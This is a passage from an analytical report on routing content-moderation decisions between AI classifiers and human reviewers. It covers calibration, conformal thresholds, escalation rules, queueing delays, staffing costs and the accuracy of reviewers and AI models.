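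The methods also need examples that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer, drawn from the same mix of items that the system will later receive. These can be hard to get because contested posts may have no correct answer and review teams change. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) adds that the standard theory assumes a fixed cost for each referral and an immediate answer, but real reviewers have queues that grow as the system escalates more. Reviewers also label only the posts they receive, so if the system is wrongly confident about some kind of post and doesn't escalate it, it will collect no evidence of the mistake.

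### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that keeps the rate of one kind of error within a chosen limit. It works with any classifier and does not need calibrated scores. Suppose a service wants to flag at most 10% of permitted comments. It runs the classifier on 999 comments that reviewers have judged permitted, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the 900th as the threshold. A new permitted comment of the same kind is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 gaps around the old scores, and 100 of those gaps are above the threshold.

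*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) applies this method to comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. With the false-alarm limit set at 10%, the system caught 70% of the toxic comments. The method guarantees the limit, but the share of toxic comments it catches depends on how good the classifier is. On the example service's million posts, the same rates would produce 99,700 false alarms and catch 2,100 violations, so only about 2% of the flagged posts would break a rule even though the guarantee held.

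The guarantee assumes that new items come from the same source as the old ones. New slang, a breaking news story or users who reword their posts to get past the filter can violate that assumption within a day. The guarantee also holds only on average. A system could flag 5% of permitted comments in nine-tenths of the traffic and 55% in the remaining tenth, perhaps written in one dialect, and still meet the 10% limit. A service can reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold for each dialect if it has enough labelled comments in each.

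Conformal methods can also produce a set of plausible labels instead of a flag. If the set for a comment contains both "toxic" and "not toxic", the model cannot separate them at the required level of confidence, which is a natural reason to ask a person to review it. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) combines these sets with a prediction of how much human annotators would disagree about the comment. Moderators set the level of predicted disagreement that triggers a review. The researchers found that training one model to predict both toxicity and disagreement gave better performance and calibration than training separate models.

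Disagreement in the training data can come from careless labelling or missing information as well as from real differences of opinion. One recommendation is to use at least 12 to 15 annotators for each item, which would be expensive for most services. The choice of calibration labels also matters, because a conformal guarantee covers only agreement with those labels. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) uses conformal scores to measure how far moderation models diverge from individual annotators, which a comparison with the majority label would not show.

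### How well confidence finds mistakes

All these methods work better if wrong decisions tend to have lower confidence than correct ones. Hu found in *Safety-Flag* (2026) that this tendency varies greatly between models. Hu ran six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety datasets, and measured the errors left after people had taken over the half of the items on which each model was least confident. The error rate on the remaining items fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate of the six. For OLMo-2-7B, which missed 54% of harmful items, it fell only to 24.7%, despite the large amount of work needed to review half the items.

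All six models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a single number chosen using labelled data. The smallest divisor for any model was 2.7, which lowers a confidence of 99% to about 85%. The correction reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It did not change how the items ranked by confidence, so a service that reviews its 1,000 least confident decisions a day would send people the same posts with or without it.

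But calibration matters a lot when the service uses a fixed threshold such as 14%. *UCCI* (2026) concludes from 75,000 queries to a commercial system that calibration deserves more engineering effort than finely adjusting the threshold. That system picked out names and similar terms in text and escalated difficult queries to a larger model, not to a person. The models in Hu's main comparison are small and fairly old, and newer ones may rank their errors better. Any service can repeat the test on its own posts by setting aside the least confident decisions and counting the errors that remain.

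An escalation rule should also be compared with never escalating. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a rule for passing school maths problems to a larger model. The rule made the right choice 73% of the time, but only 20% of the problems needed escalation, so never escalating would have been right 80% of the time. A less accurate rule can still save money, even with many unnecessary escalations, if a missed error costs 25 times as much as a review, as in the worked example.

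Escalating to a larger model is cheaper than asking a person, but it does not help with every hard item. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) tested two models on 1,405 labelling tasks from online retail. On the 22% of items that its system marked as ambiguous, the standard model was right 40% of the time and the reasoning model only 34%. On about half of these items, both models were wrong. Even always picking the better model for each item would have given 79% accuracy overall, which is lower than the accuracy of the methods that could also send items to people.

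### Predicting a language model's mistakes

A service can train a second model to predict when the first is wrong, instead of relying on a single confidence score. *LLM Performance Predictors* gives the most detailed test of this approach in content moderation. The researchers asked language models whether a text or video fell into a given category, such as violence. The models could answer yes or no, or choose one of two labels for cases they could not decide. One label meant that evidence was missing, for example because a video frame was unclear, and the other meant that the policy did not cover the case or defined it poorly.

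The second model, a simple linear one, received three kinds of signal:

- how the first model's probability was spread over its possible answers, including the gap between the top two
- the confidence the first model stated, from 0 to 100
- whether it had chosen one of the two labels for undecided cases

A second model learned from labelled examples to estimate the chance that the first model's answer was correct. Removing any of the three signals raised the estimated cost, and the answer probabilities were the most important signal for most models. The researchers tried having the models reason step by step before answering, but left this out of the reported results because it made the models more confident without improving calibration.

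An undecided case labeled as missing evidence goes to a senior reviewer, while one labeled as unclear policy goes to the people who write the policy, who can settle many similar cases with one change. The models chose these two labels for fewer than 5% of the videos, so most escalations came without a stated reason.

The researchers tested the system on about 900 decisions on English text, 150 of them wrong. For GPT-4o-mini, never escalating had an expected cost of $127. The best single signal escalated 37% of decisions and raised the expected cost to $132, while the second model escalated 16% and lowered it to $38. Costs also fell for the six other models tested on text, though the ranking of GPT-4o's correct and incorrect answers hardly improved.

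Results on video were weaker. The test covered 12 languages and about 300 decisions, 45 of them wrong. GPT-4o-mini's expected cost fell from $37 to $22, but GPT-4.1-mini's fell only from $32 to $30. The second model did not reduce the cost for two Qwen models and one Llama model.

The formula behind the dollar figures counts some savings twice, because it adds a cost for each error the system misses and also subtracts the value of each error it catches. The $38 is therefore not the total cost. Based on the published scores, the second model caught about 105 of GPT-4o-mini's 150 errors. At the stated prices, the 148 reviews would cost about $80 and the missed errors about $40, for a total of roughly $120, barely less than the $127 for doing nothing.

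That margin is narrow because the researchers assumed that a review costs 0.64 times as much as an error. At that ratio, even a perfect reviewer would be worth paying only when the model was more than 64% likely to be wrong. In the worked example, the ratio is 0.04. The researchers estimated the cost of an error from the business a company loses when customers leave, so their estimate leaves out harm to the people who see or write the posts.

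The system's clearest benefit was that it avoided unnecessary reviews. The best single signal caught slightly more errors, about 117, but needed 331 escalations. If a review cost only 4% as much as an error and each system made the same decisions, the single signal would have a slightly lower total cost. The paper also reports results for other cost ratios, but they are hard to reconcile with its formula. With decisions held fixed, the total cost should rise steadily as reviews become more expensive, but for GPT-4o-mini on text it falls from 78 to 38 and then rises to 178.

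Seven of the nine authors worked at Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content and could benefit from a favourable result. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also much less capable than those available in late 2026. A newer model would probably make fewer and different mistakes, so a service would have to retrain the second model whenever it replaced the first.

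### Disagreement and costly errors

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, tested whether one confidence score can find both the posts that divide people and the posts on which an automatic mistake would be serious, which are not always the same. The test used 142,658 online comments, each labelled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic. Yadav mainly tested an unnamed commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities and costs about $0.000025 per comment.

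Yadav measured the results with AUROC (the same measure as the ROC AUC used earlier to compare classifiers). Here it is the chance that the signal ranks a random comment from the quarter of comments raters disagreed on most as more uncertain than a random comment from the rest. The model's own confidence scored 0.46, no better than guessing. The model often assigned high confidence to its answers on sarcastic or coded remarks that split the raters.

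The model did much better at identifying contested comments when Yadav broke the question into parts. Alongside the main question, it answered separate ones about insults, threats, obscenity and three other kinds of toxicity. A comment was probably contested if several of these answers were close to 50%, and this measure reached an AUROC of 0.75. The extra questions cost almost nothing on this service because of how the vendor charges for them.

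Confidence was nevertheless the better guide to high-penalty errors. Yadav set a penalty of 5 for leaving up a toxic comment, 1 for removing a harmless one and 0.5 for a review, and assumed that a review resolved whether the comment was toxic. The table applies these penalties to four comments, treating the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the chance that it is toxic.

| Raters who call it toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Saved by a review |
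|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.98 | Nothing |
| 17% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | Nothing |
| 95% | 4.75 | 0.05 | Nothing |

Raters disagree most about the comment at 50%, but removing it automatically costs no more than reviewing it. Reviewing the comment at 17% costs less than either automatic choice. With these costs, review is worthwhile between 10% and 50%, a range centered well below the middle of the scale.

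Yadav averaged the cost over different amounts of review. Ranking comments by confidence gave an average of 0.504, ranking them by the spread over sub-questions gave 0.542 and choosing them at random gave 0.546. Perfect knowledge would have given 0.417, so ranking by confidence achieved about a third of the possible improvement over random choice. It did better than ranking by the spread in 12 of 15 combinations of error costs. The spread did better only when a missed toxic comment cost twice as much as a wrongful removal.

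Choosing the comments the model was least sure about worked best partly by luck. The model was so overconfident that when it predicted a 50% chance of toxicity, only about 24% of raters agreed. The actual chance of toxicity for those comments was therefore near 17%, the point at which removing a comment starts to have a lower expected loss than leaving it up. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, choosing the comments nearest 50% did worse than choosing at random. A service with calibrated probabilities should calculate the expected loss of the better automatic choice for each comment, either removing it or leaving it up, and review the comments where that loss is highest.

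The result for disagreement depends heavily on the model and the data. On 435 comments that several systems scored, the gap was much smaller, with the commercial model's confidence scoring 0.56 and its spread 0.61. For specialist toxicity classifiers such as Google's Perspective, confidence found disagreement better than the spread did. On a separate set of 7,599 comments labelled for hate speech, the spread scored only 0.52. Yadav thinks the questions about toxicity did not match what those raters disagreed about. A comparison of accuracy and calibration included newer general models, among them GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, but used only 56 comments. Yadav, who works at Google, does not name the commercial model, so buyers cannot tell whether the findings apply to the product they are considering.

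Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, had more success on 1,000 comments from the same hate speech collection. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-Nano, five sets of instructions, each stressing a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. They then compared the five decisions and the reasons for them. Human raters disagreed most about comments on which the five versions gave similar reasons but reached different conclusions. This method identified the comments that most divided people better than the model's stated confidence did (AUROC of 0.72 versus 0.61). The advantage disappeared when all five versions had the same instructions.

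The method may be hard to use for routing. At least four of the five versions agreed on only 238 of the 1,000 comments, so escalating every disagreement would send three-quarters of this sample to people. Reviewing only those with similar reasons and different conclusions would reduce the number to 127. Among the comments on which the versions agreed, people disagreed more when the versions gave similar reasons than when they gave different ones. This is odd because the researchers regard similar reasons and a shared conclusion as a sign that software can decide. Only 41 comments fell into that group, so the result may be chance. Wawer and Chudziak did not test the method with professional moderators and say it needs such a trial before anyone deploys it.

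Which items a service should escalate therefore depends on what it wants from its reviewers. If it wants them to settle contested questions of value, it should escalate posts on which people are likely to disagree, and check that its signal predicts disagreement on its own content. If it wants to reduce harmful mistakes, it should rank posts by the expected harm from a mistake.

### Four routing rules compared

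Most services turn these ideas into one or more of four simple rules.

| Rule | Which posts people see | Main strength | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score band | Those between two thresholds | Cheap and easy to adjust | Misses errors made with high confidence |
| Ranking by harm and reach | Those that could do most damage soonest | Uses scarce time where errors cost most | Posts with small audiences may never reach the top |
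| Category rule | Everything in chosen categories | Does not rely on the model's confidence | Fails when software puts a post in the wrong category |
| Random sample | A fixed share, chosen by chance | Can reveal errors nobody expected | Finds very few rare violations |

How well a score band works depends on how reliable the scores are. An overconfident model will give many of its mistakes scores outside the band, so reviewers won't see them. People trying to evade the rules can also reword their posts until they score just below the lower threshold. The band needs regular checks because a change of model or a busy news day may double the number of posts sent to reviewers, even if the thresholds stay the same.

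Ranking by harm and reach can catch a dangerous post that a score band might miss, such as the Pakistani blasphemy video. But reach is a poor measure of harm to one person. A ranking that relies on predicted views would put a threat sent to a single former partner near the bottom. Posts in languages with few speakers are at a similar disadvantage. A service can reserve part of its reviewers' time for these cases, or raise a post's priority the longer it waits.

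Escalating every item in a category makes sense where the law requires human review or a mistake could be fatal. However, software usually assigns the category, and if it classifies a suicide note as song lyrics, the rule for suicide notes never applies. User reports can help by putting misclassified items into the right category. Broad categories also waste effort, since a rule that sends every post about war to a specialist will also send posts about board games and school essays.

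Random sampling does not depend on the software's judgement, but it is too inefficient to be the main way to find rare violations. Among the posts that the example classifier does not flag, about one in 3,300 breaks a rule, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of them would have roughly a one-in-four chance of finding any violation. A small random sample is more useful for audits.

A service can combine these rules by first sending people the categories that always need human review and setting aside a small random sample. It can then rank the remaining posts by the expected saving from a review, (p − q) × E − R, and start with the largest. Suppose a review costs $0.20 and the reviewer would be wrong 10% of the time. An obscure joke has a 45% chance of a wrong automatic decision, which would cost $5, while a widely shared accusation has a 20% chance of one that would cost $50. The expected saving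 is $1.55 for the joke and $4.80 for the accusation, so the accusation should be reviewed first even though the software is more confident about it. If reviewers run out of time before they reach the joke, it gets an automatic decision, even though a review would have been worth the money.

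## What review costs in time, staff and delay

The example classifier flags 12,670 posts a day. At 100 posts an hour, reviewing them takes about 127 reviewer-hours, or about 16 eight-hour shifts. If reviewers earn $20 an hour, each review costs $0.20, the figure used in the escalation rule, and the daily total is about $2,530. Having three people read each flagged post would take about 48 shifts and cost about $7,600 a day.

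A real service would need more staff than this. Productive hours often differ from hours at work, according to *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), which describes a simulator that Facebook built to plan its review operation. If reviewers spend six and a half hours of each shift on posts, 16 shifts become 20. Filling even 16 shifts a day, seven days a week, takes 23 people working five days each, not counting holidays and sick leave.

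Extra reviewers may cost more than they save. If each reviewer is wrong on 10% of posts and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority of three is wrong on 2.8%, which avoids about 910 mistakes a day compared with a single reviewer. At $5 a mistake, that saves $4,560 a day, but the extra reviews cost $5,070. Having two people review each post and calling a third only when they disagree, which happens on 18% of posts, reduces the cost of extra reviews to $2,990. The error rate stays the same because a third vote cannot overturn two that match. Both arrangements help less in practice because reviewers who misunderstand a policy in the same way will make the same mistakes.

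### Why queues grow before reviewers are fully busy

Sixteen shifts can handle 12,800 posts a day, 130 more than arrive. With 15 shifts, reviewers can read 12,000, so 670 more posts go unread every day and the backlog reaches about 20,000 in a month. Even with 16 shifts, if one reviewer is ill for a day, the 670 posts left over take about five days to clear.

Queues form well before reviewers run out of time, because posts arrive in bursts and some take longer to judge than others. A reviewer with nothing to do at ten o'clock cannot save those minutes for a rush at half past. The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, who takes posts in order of arrival. Posts arrive at random and reviews vary randomly around an average length. If u is the share of time the reviewer is busy, then

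average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

At 36 seconds a review, the average wait for a single reviewer is 2.4 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 11.4 minutes at 95%. The table compares these waits with those for ten equally busy reviewers who share one queue.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, one reviewer | Average wait, ten sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4 minutes | 7 seconds |
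| 90% | 5.4 minutes | 24 seconds |
| 95% | 11.4 minutes | 1 minute |
| 99% | 59 minutes | 6 minutes |

With the 16 shifts in the example, reviewers would be busy 99% of the time, so a manager who looked only at wages would think the staffing was ideal.

Facebook's simulator produced the same pattern. Makhijani and colleagues used it to test a plan to move one queue to a review site in Texas, which would have raised the workload there from 96.4% to 99.6% of the available hours. In the simulation, the average time from a post entering the queue to a decision rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. The one-reviewer formula predicts about a ninefold increase. The engineers say the numbers in their charts indicate only the direction of change, and these figures probably deserve the same caution.

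Reviewers' working hours can affect delays more than any of this. Suppose flagged posts arrive evenly around the clock but all 16 reviewers work the same daytime shift. About 8,400 posts are waiting when the shift starts, and the reviewers clear the backlog just before it ends. The average post waits about eight hours, even though the service employs enough people to review every post.

### Small language teams

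When ten reviewers share a queue, posts have short waits because each can go to whoever is free. If the ten are busy 95% of the time, the wait is one minute. A reviewer working alone would have to be idle more than a third of the time to match that. Small language teams have the same problem. A language that supplies 1% of the flagged posts provides about 76 minutes of work a day. Keeping a speaker on duty around the clock would take three shifts, and the reviewers would be busy 5% of the time. Having only one daytime speaker saves two shifts, but posts that arrive in the evening wait until morning.

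Large teams can lose the same advantage if they split their work into separate queues. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) reports that platforms typically assign posts to reviewers at random to keep workloads fair, which gives each reviewer a separate queue. Posts sent to a team of ten then wait as long as they would if each reviewer worked alone. Separate queues for every type of content have a similar effect. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, by Lykouris and Weng, recommends grouping types that take about the same time to review. This works for spam and nudity, for example, but posts in Arabic and German can share a queue only if the reviewers read both languages.

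### What Twitter would have had to spend

The Twitter audit by Tonneau and colleagues contains the fullest public estimate of what human review would cost a large platform. Three people labelled each of its 540,000 tweets under Twitter's policy on hateful conduct. The tweets were sampled from a complete record of one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 a day, which is close to the prevalence in the worked example.

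No threshold gave both high precision and high recall, so Twitter could not have left removal to the software. The scores worked much better for ranking tweets for review. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, where roughly one tweet in 22 was hateful, compared with one in 345 overall. But that 3.2% still amounts to about 3 million tweets a day in the eight languages, and having one person read each tweet would take some 3,900 shifts a day.

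Reviewers find less hate the further down the list they read. *NaijaHate* (2024) estimates this for Nigerian Twitter, which carried about 920,000 tweets a day. Reviewing the top 1%, or 9,200 tweets, catches 60% of the hate and would take about 12 eight-hour shifts at 100 tweets an hour. Reviewing the top 10% catches 76% but would take 115 shifts. In *HateDay* (2024), an earlier paper on the audit's data, reviewing the top 1% catches only 20% to 40% of hate in most of the languages and countries.

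Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers who start with the hateful tweets that many people see. They ranked tweets by predicted hatefulness multiplied by the logarithm of early engagement, meaning the likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes. The logarithm keeps a few viral tweets from dominating the ranking. They measured exposure as the total early engagement with hateful tweets. With the staff Twitter had reported, the simulated review prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure across the six languages with staffing figures.

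The researchers then calculated the yearly cost of doing better. Percentages in the table are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Language | Preventing 80% of exposure | Reviewing 80% of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| German | $21 million | $14 million |
| All eight | 7.9% | 16.6% |

Exposure to hateful tweets usually takes fewer resources to reduce because few of these tweets attract attention. Two-thirds had no early engagement, and the top 11% received 80% of all early engagement. German is an exception, perhaps because the two columns come from different samples of tweets.

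The cost for English is far below the UK's maximum fine of 10% of turnover, and the cost for German is less than half the €50 million maximum under the German law then in force. The cost for all eight languages, 7.9% of turnover, is above the Digital Services Act's maximum fine of 6%, although no single regulator is responsible for all that content.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persists because of how platforms allocate resources, not because of technical limits. Twitter's treatment of other content supports this conclusion. Five months later, scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely than neutral tweets to be gone, after adjustment for other characteristics, while hateful tweets were hardly more likely to be gone. The conclusion seems fair for English and German. It is weaker for Arabic and Turkish, where review is expensive largely because of a technical limit, the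 software's poor ranking of hateful content.

### How far to trust the estimate

The researchers chose a slow and careful form of review so that their figures would err on the high side. Three people read each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour. That rate comes from a 2020 report by Paul Barrett, which found that platform moderators handle 600 to 800 items a day. With one reader, the cost for all eight languages falls from 7.9% of revenue to 2.6%, and with one reader at 200 tweets an hour it falls to 1.3%.

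The wage assumptions, by contrast, lower the estimate. The researchers started from $20 an hour in the United States and adjusted it for local prices, which gives $4.53 an hour for Arabic, based on prices in Egypt. Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages takes 21,665 full-time positions, and the published cost implies an average wage of about $6.30 an hour. If every reviewer earned $20 an hour, the cost would be about 25% of revenue. The figures also leave out managers, training, offices and software.

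The assumption of prompt action inflates the result in two ways. First, the simulated reviewers rank tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes, and the simulation then counts that same engagement as prevented. A real reviewer cannot prevent likes that have already happened and has to guess which tweets will spread next. Second, the simulation ranks a whole day's tweets at once, so it has no queue. A platform that ran its reviewers at 99% of capacity would act later and prevent less.

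In the simulation, reviewers catch every hateful tweet they read, although the trained annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50. The estimate includes no cost for removing harmless tweets, and the audit covers only text, which people can judge faster than video.

The data are also old, and it is unclear how that affects the results. The staffing figures date from October 2023, after Twitter's new owner had cut jobs, so the earlier staff may have prevented more than 24.5% of exposure. Newer models might rank tweets better than the software in the simulation, which was mostly Google's Perspective. The researchers tested GPT-5.1, but only on yes-or-no answers, which cannot be used to rank tweets. For a service planning its own staffing, the dollar figures are less useful than the finding that cost depends heavily on how well software ranks posts in each language and on whether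 reviewers see the widely read posts first.

### How fast reviewers work

The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Metrics for Content Moderation* defines review time as the time a moderator takes to examine an item and decide. Turnaround also includes the time the item waits for review. Platforms measure both, but most public figures for review time come from workers and the researchers or campaigners who interviewed them.

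Moderators in India assess around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* quotes a worker who told the labour rights group Equidem that he had to get through 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, at 7 to 12 seconds each. Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling* attributes the same numbers to workers in Colombia and Kenya. Even 1,000 cases at 12 seconds each would take only three hours and 20 minutes, so either workers spend much of the shift on something else or the times cover only part of the work.

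Moderators in Nairobi who worked for Meta through a contractor had to act on each item within 50 seconds, according to accounts relayed in Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content*. The table converts these figures into the number of staff the example service would need, assuming eight-hour shifts.

| Source of the figure | Reported pace | Items an hour | Shifts for 12,670 posts |
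|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett, cited by Tonneau and colleagues | 600–800 a day | 75–100 | 16–22 |
| Research in India, from University of Queensland | 1,500 a shift | 188 | 9 |
| Worker's account, from IHRB | 700–1,000 a shift | 88–125 | 13–19 |
| Workers' accounts, from Zeale | At most 50 seconds each | At least 72 | Up to 22 |

The fastest pace would need fewer than half as many shifts as the slowest, but the work may not be equivalent. High targets wear reviewers down and also influence which items they choose. The moderators in India often prioritized whatever took the least time, and the University of Queensland links this to harmful posts staying up and inoffensive ones coming down. A service should time its reviewers on its own content, separately for text and video and for each language, before it uses any of these numbers.

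Wages vary even more than speed. Pay in the Nairobi accounts was about $1.50 an hour. Friedrichs reports for the broadcaster ZDF, in *Content-Moderation für TikTok*, that young Germans moderating for TikTok at a contractor in Lisbon received a base wage of five euros an hour plus housing and food allowances. At $1.50 an hour and 50 seconds an item, each review costs about two cents in wages, a tenth of the figure in the worked example.

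### The price of machine and human review

Price is an obvious attraction of plans like the one reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The most recent figures come from *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), which tested several models by having them apply the written policy of the social network Bluesky to 4,000 posts containing text and images. One pass through the posts with a commercial model cost between $17 and $63, or 0.4 to 1.6 cents a post, and giving the model more of the policy raised the price. Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download and run, handled about 49 posts a minute with the full policy, roughly 29 times the pace of the reviewers in the example.

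A commercial model is therefore at least 12 times cheaper per post than a reviewer paid $20 an hour, but not much cheaper than one paid $1.50. Having the model read a million posts a day would cost $4,250 to $15,750, more than the $2,530 for human review of the flagged posts. Running it on only the 12,670 flagged posts would cost $54 to $200. Even at the higher price, it would pay for itself if it correctly cleared 1,000 of them so that reviewers didn't have to read them.

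Whether it would clear them correctly is less certain. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, caught 67% of the harmful ones, and 55% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Bluesky's own system flagged no harmless posts but caught only 12% of the harmful ones. These percentages are rough because only about 27 of the posts were harmful. The researchers also labelled the posts themselves.

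*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of labelling 1,500 videos with professional reviewers and with AI models. The reviewers cost $974, or about 65 cents a video, which the researchers calculated from review time and hourly pay. The six AI models cost between $25 and $459 each for the same job. The most expensive was Llama 3.2, a free model that the researchers ran on a local machine and priced at Google's rates for renting similar hardware. The researchers work at Zefr, an advertising-safety company that also employed seven of the nine people who wrote *LLM Performance Predictors*.

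The reviewers scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and the best models scored 0.91. That gap probably overstates the human advantage, because the models were scored against the reviewers' own labels, while the reviewers were scored by a senior colleague who checked a sample of those labels. The models are also several generations old.

How much an AI filter saves depends on how much of the content is risky, as the Zefr figures show. Gemini 2.0 Flash missed only 2% of the risky videos, so it could plausibly screen videos before human review. It would pass on about 960 of the 1,500 videos, and the total cost would be roughly $680, a saving of 30%. More than half of these videos were risky, which left little for the filter to discard, whereas a filter can discard nearly everything when only 0.3% of posts break a rule.

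### Ways to save reviewers' time

The largest platforms cannot hire enough reviewers to read every post. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* cites Facebook figures from mid-2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. If every reviewer worked eight hours a day, every day, at 100 items an hour, together they could read 0.6% of the posts. Most savings come from reviewing fewer items or reviewing them in a better order, and both have drawbacks.

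Grouping duplicates is the simplest way to save review time. When two users report the same post at different times, Facebook's system creates two separate jobs, according to Makhijani and colleagues. If a fifth of the 12,670 items were repeats, merging them would save 25 hours a day, or about three shifts. But one wrong decision would then apply to every copy. Merging near-copies is riskier because a small edit can change the meaning, as when someone changed two words in the headline of the misleading health image and made it accurate. A second report may also contain an explanation that the first did not, so the reviewer should see all the reports together.

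If a service stops recommending a suspect post until somebody has read it, a queue of several hours does less damage and reviewers can safely be busier. TikTok goes further and scans videos before they reach the recommendation feed. According to company figures reported in The Korea Times' *Inside TikTok's transparency center* (2026), 57.4% of the videos TikTok removed in South Korea in early 2026 had no views. The figure excludes harmful videos that TikTok missed.

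In the example, the service would restrict 9,970 posts a day from people who did nothing wrong. A ten-minute limit would hardly matter to most users, but an eight-hour one could ruin a post about a football match or an election. Software has to apply these limits because reviewers with quotas may not bother. NRI Affairs reports that one moderator in India told researchers he would never recommend reducing a post's reach, since doing so takes time.

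Reviewing posts in order of reach prevents more harm with the same number of reviews. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) lists three methods that platforms use to order posts for review. One starts with the posts most likely to break the platform's rules. The other two multiply that likelihood by the post's recent views or by its predicted future views. All three can waste reviews on posts that will soon get few views.

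In the researchers' example, one person can review one post an hour (the length of the period is arbitrary). A text post and a video arrive every hour, and both are equally likely to break a rule. The text gets 2 views an hour for five hours. The video gets 3 in its first hour, after which half of all videos get none and the other half get 6 an hour for four more hours. A new video has more current views than a text and more expected views in total (15 against 10), so under either view-based rule the reviewer always chooses the new video. Half of those reviews achieve almost nothing. It is better to review the text first, and to review the video an hour later only if it is still getting views.

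Their practical version scores each post as follows:

priority = chance of a violation × (views in the last period + predicted future views, up to a cap)

The cap stops a post with a tiny chance of enormous popularity from moving up the queue too early. In simulations with real viewing histories from YouTube, the rule needed 11% to 20% fewer reviewer-hours than existing methods to prevent the same number of harmful views. The example service would need about two or three fewer shifts a day. The researchers, two of whom work at Meta, invented the probabilities that each video broke a rule, and they report no trial on a live platform.

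Reviewing posts in order of reach neglects those with small audiences, and the usual remedies have drawbacks. Makhijani and colleagues found in simulations that raising a post's priority the longer it waited reduced the number of missed deadlines but slowed review of the most urgent cases. Reserving a fixed share of reviews for a lower-priority queue did worse than strict priority when reviewers were scarce, but better when there were more.

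A service can also change what it escalates as the queue grows. Lykouris and Weng point out in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* that fixed thresholds send too many posts to review on a busy day and too few on a quiet one. Under their rule, the system escalates a post only if the expected harm of relying on software is greater than an amount that rises with the number of similar posts already waiting. If each new review in the worked example displaces another that would have saved $0.80, the full cost of a review rises from $0.20 to $1.00, and the threshold for escalation rises from 14% to 30%.

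The rule's losses, measured against an ideal policy with the same staff, provably grow no faster than the square root of the time a post stays in view. Losses from using only software or sending every post to people can grow in direct proportion to that time. The proof assumes that reviewers are always right. In practice, the rule can also treat two identical posts differently because one arrived during a rush, which a service may find hard to explain to the user whose post was treated worse.

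Finally, a service can try to shorten each review. Kath and colleagues describe language models that highlight the parts of a policy relevant to a post, so the reviewer doesn't have to search a long document. If this cut the average review from 36 seconds to 30, the example service would need 14 shifts instead of 16. But a reviewer who reads only the highlighted clause will miss any exception the model overlooked.

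## How accurate reviewers are, alone and with AI suggestions

The escalation rule and the staffing estimates are based on the assumption that a reviewer is wrong on 10% of posts. A service can measure its own reviewers' error rate and use that instead, but it first has to decide what counts as a correct answer.

### What counts as a correct decision

A reviewer's accuracy can mean agreement with an expert, with the majority of several reviewers or with the written policy. These standards can conflict over a single post. Suppose a gay man uses a slur about himself, which the policy allows. Three of five reviewers don't realize he is referring to himself and vote to remove the post, but an expert who checks his profile would leave it up. Another reviewer who removes the post is accurate by the majority standard but not by the other two.

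A reviewer's agreement with an expert measures accuracy only to the extent that the expert is right. *A human-ML collaboration framework for improving video content reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google operation with 400 generalist reviewers and 150 experts who had made better decisions over a long period. The experts have no fixed productivity targets, so they can spend more time on each video. The researchers scored generalists against one expert per video, so a generalist who was right was marked wrong if the expert had made a mistake.

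Judging reviewers against a majority vote reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it penalises a reviewer who notices something the others missed. On contested posts, it also counts a minority opinion as an error.

Even the written policy, which seems the most objective standard, has to be interpreted. Majumdar and colleagues counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and about 26,000 in Meta's. They asked two AI models to cite the rules behind their decisions on Bluesky posts. When the models disagreed about whether a post was rude, one tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the other the exceptions to it.

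If two experts agree on only 92% of posts, it matters little whether a reviewer agrees with one of them on 93% or 95%. For the same reason, Meta's claim that its AI makes fewer mistakes than people is hard to assess without knowing who decided which answers were right.

### People and models on the same items

Majumdar and colleagues tested models on random Bluesky posts, posts that Bluesky had already labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations such as universities and news media. Each set had 1,000 posts. The random posts were the hardest, and the best model caught only two-thirds of the harmful material in them. The table shows the results for two commercial models that received the full policy.

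| Set of posts | Share harmful | Gemini 3.5 precision | Gemini 3.5 recall | GPT-5.6 precision | GPT-5.6 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | 55% | 67% | 31% | 58% |
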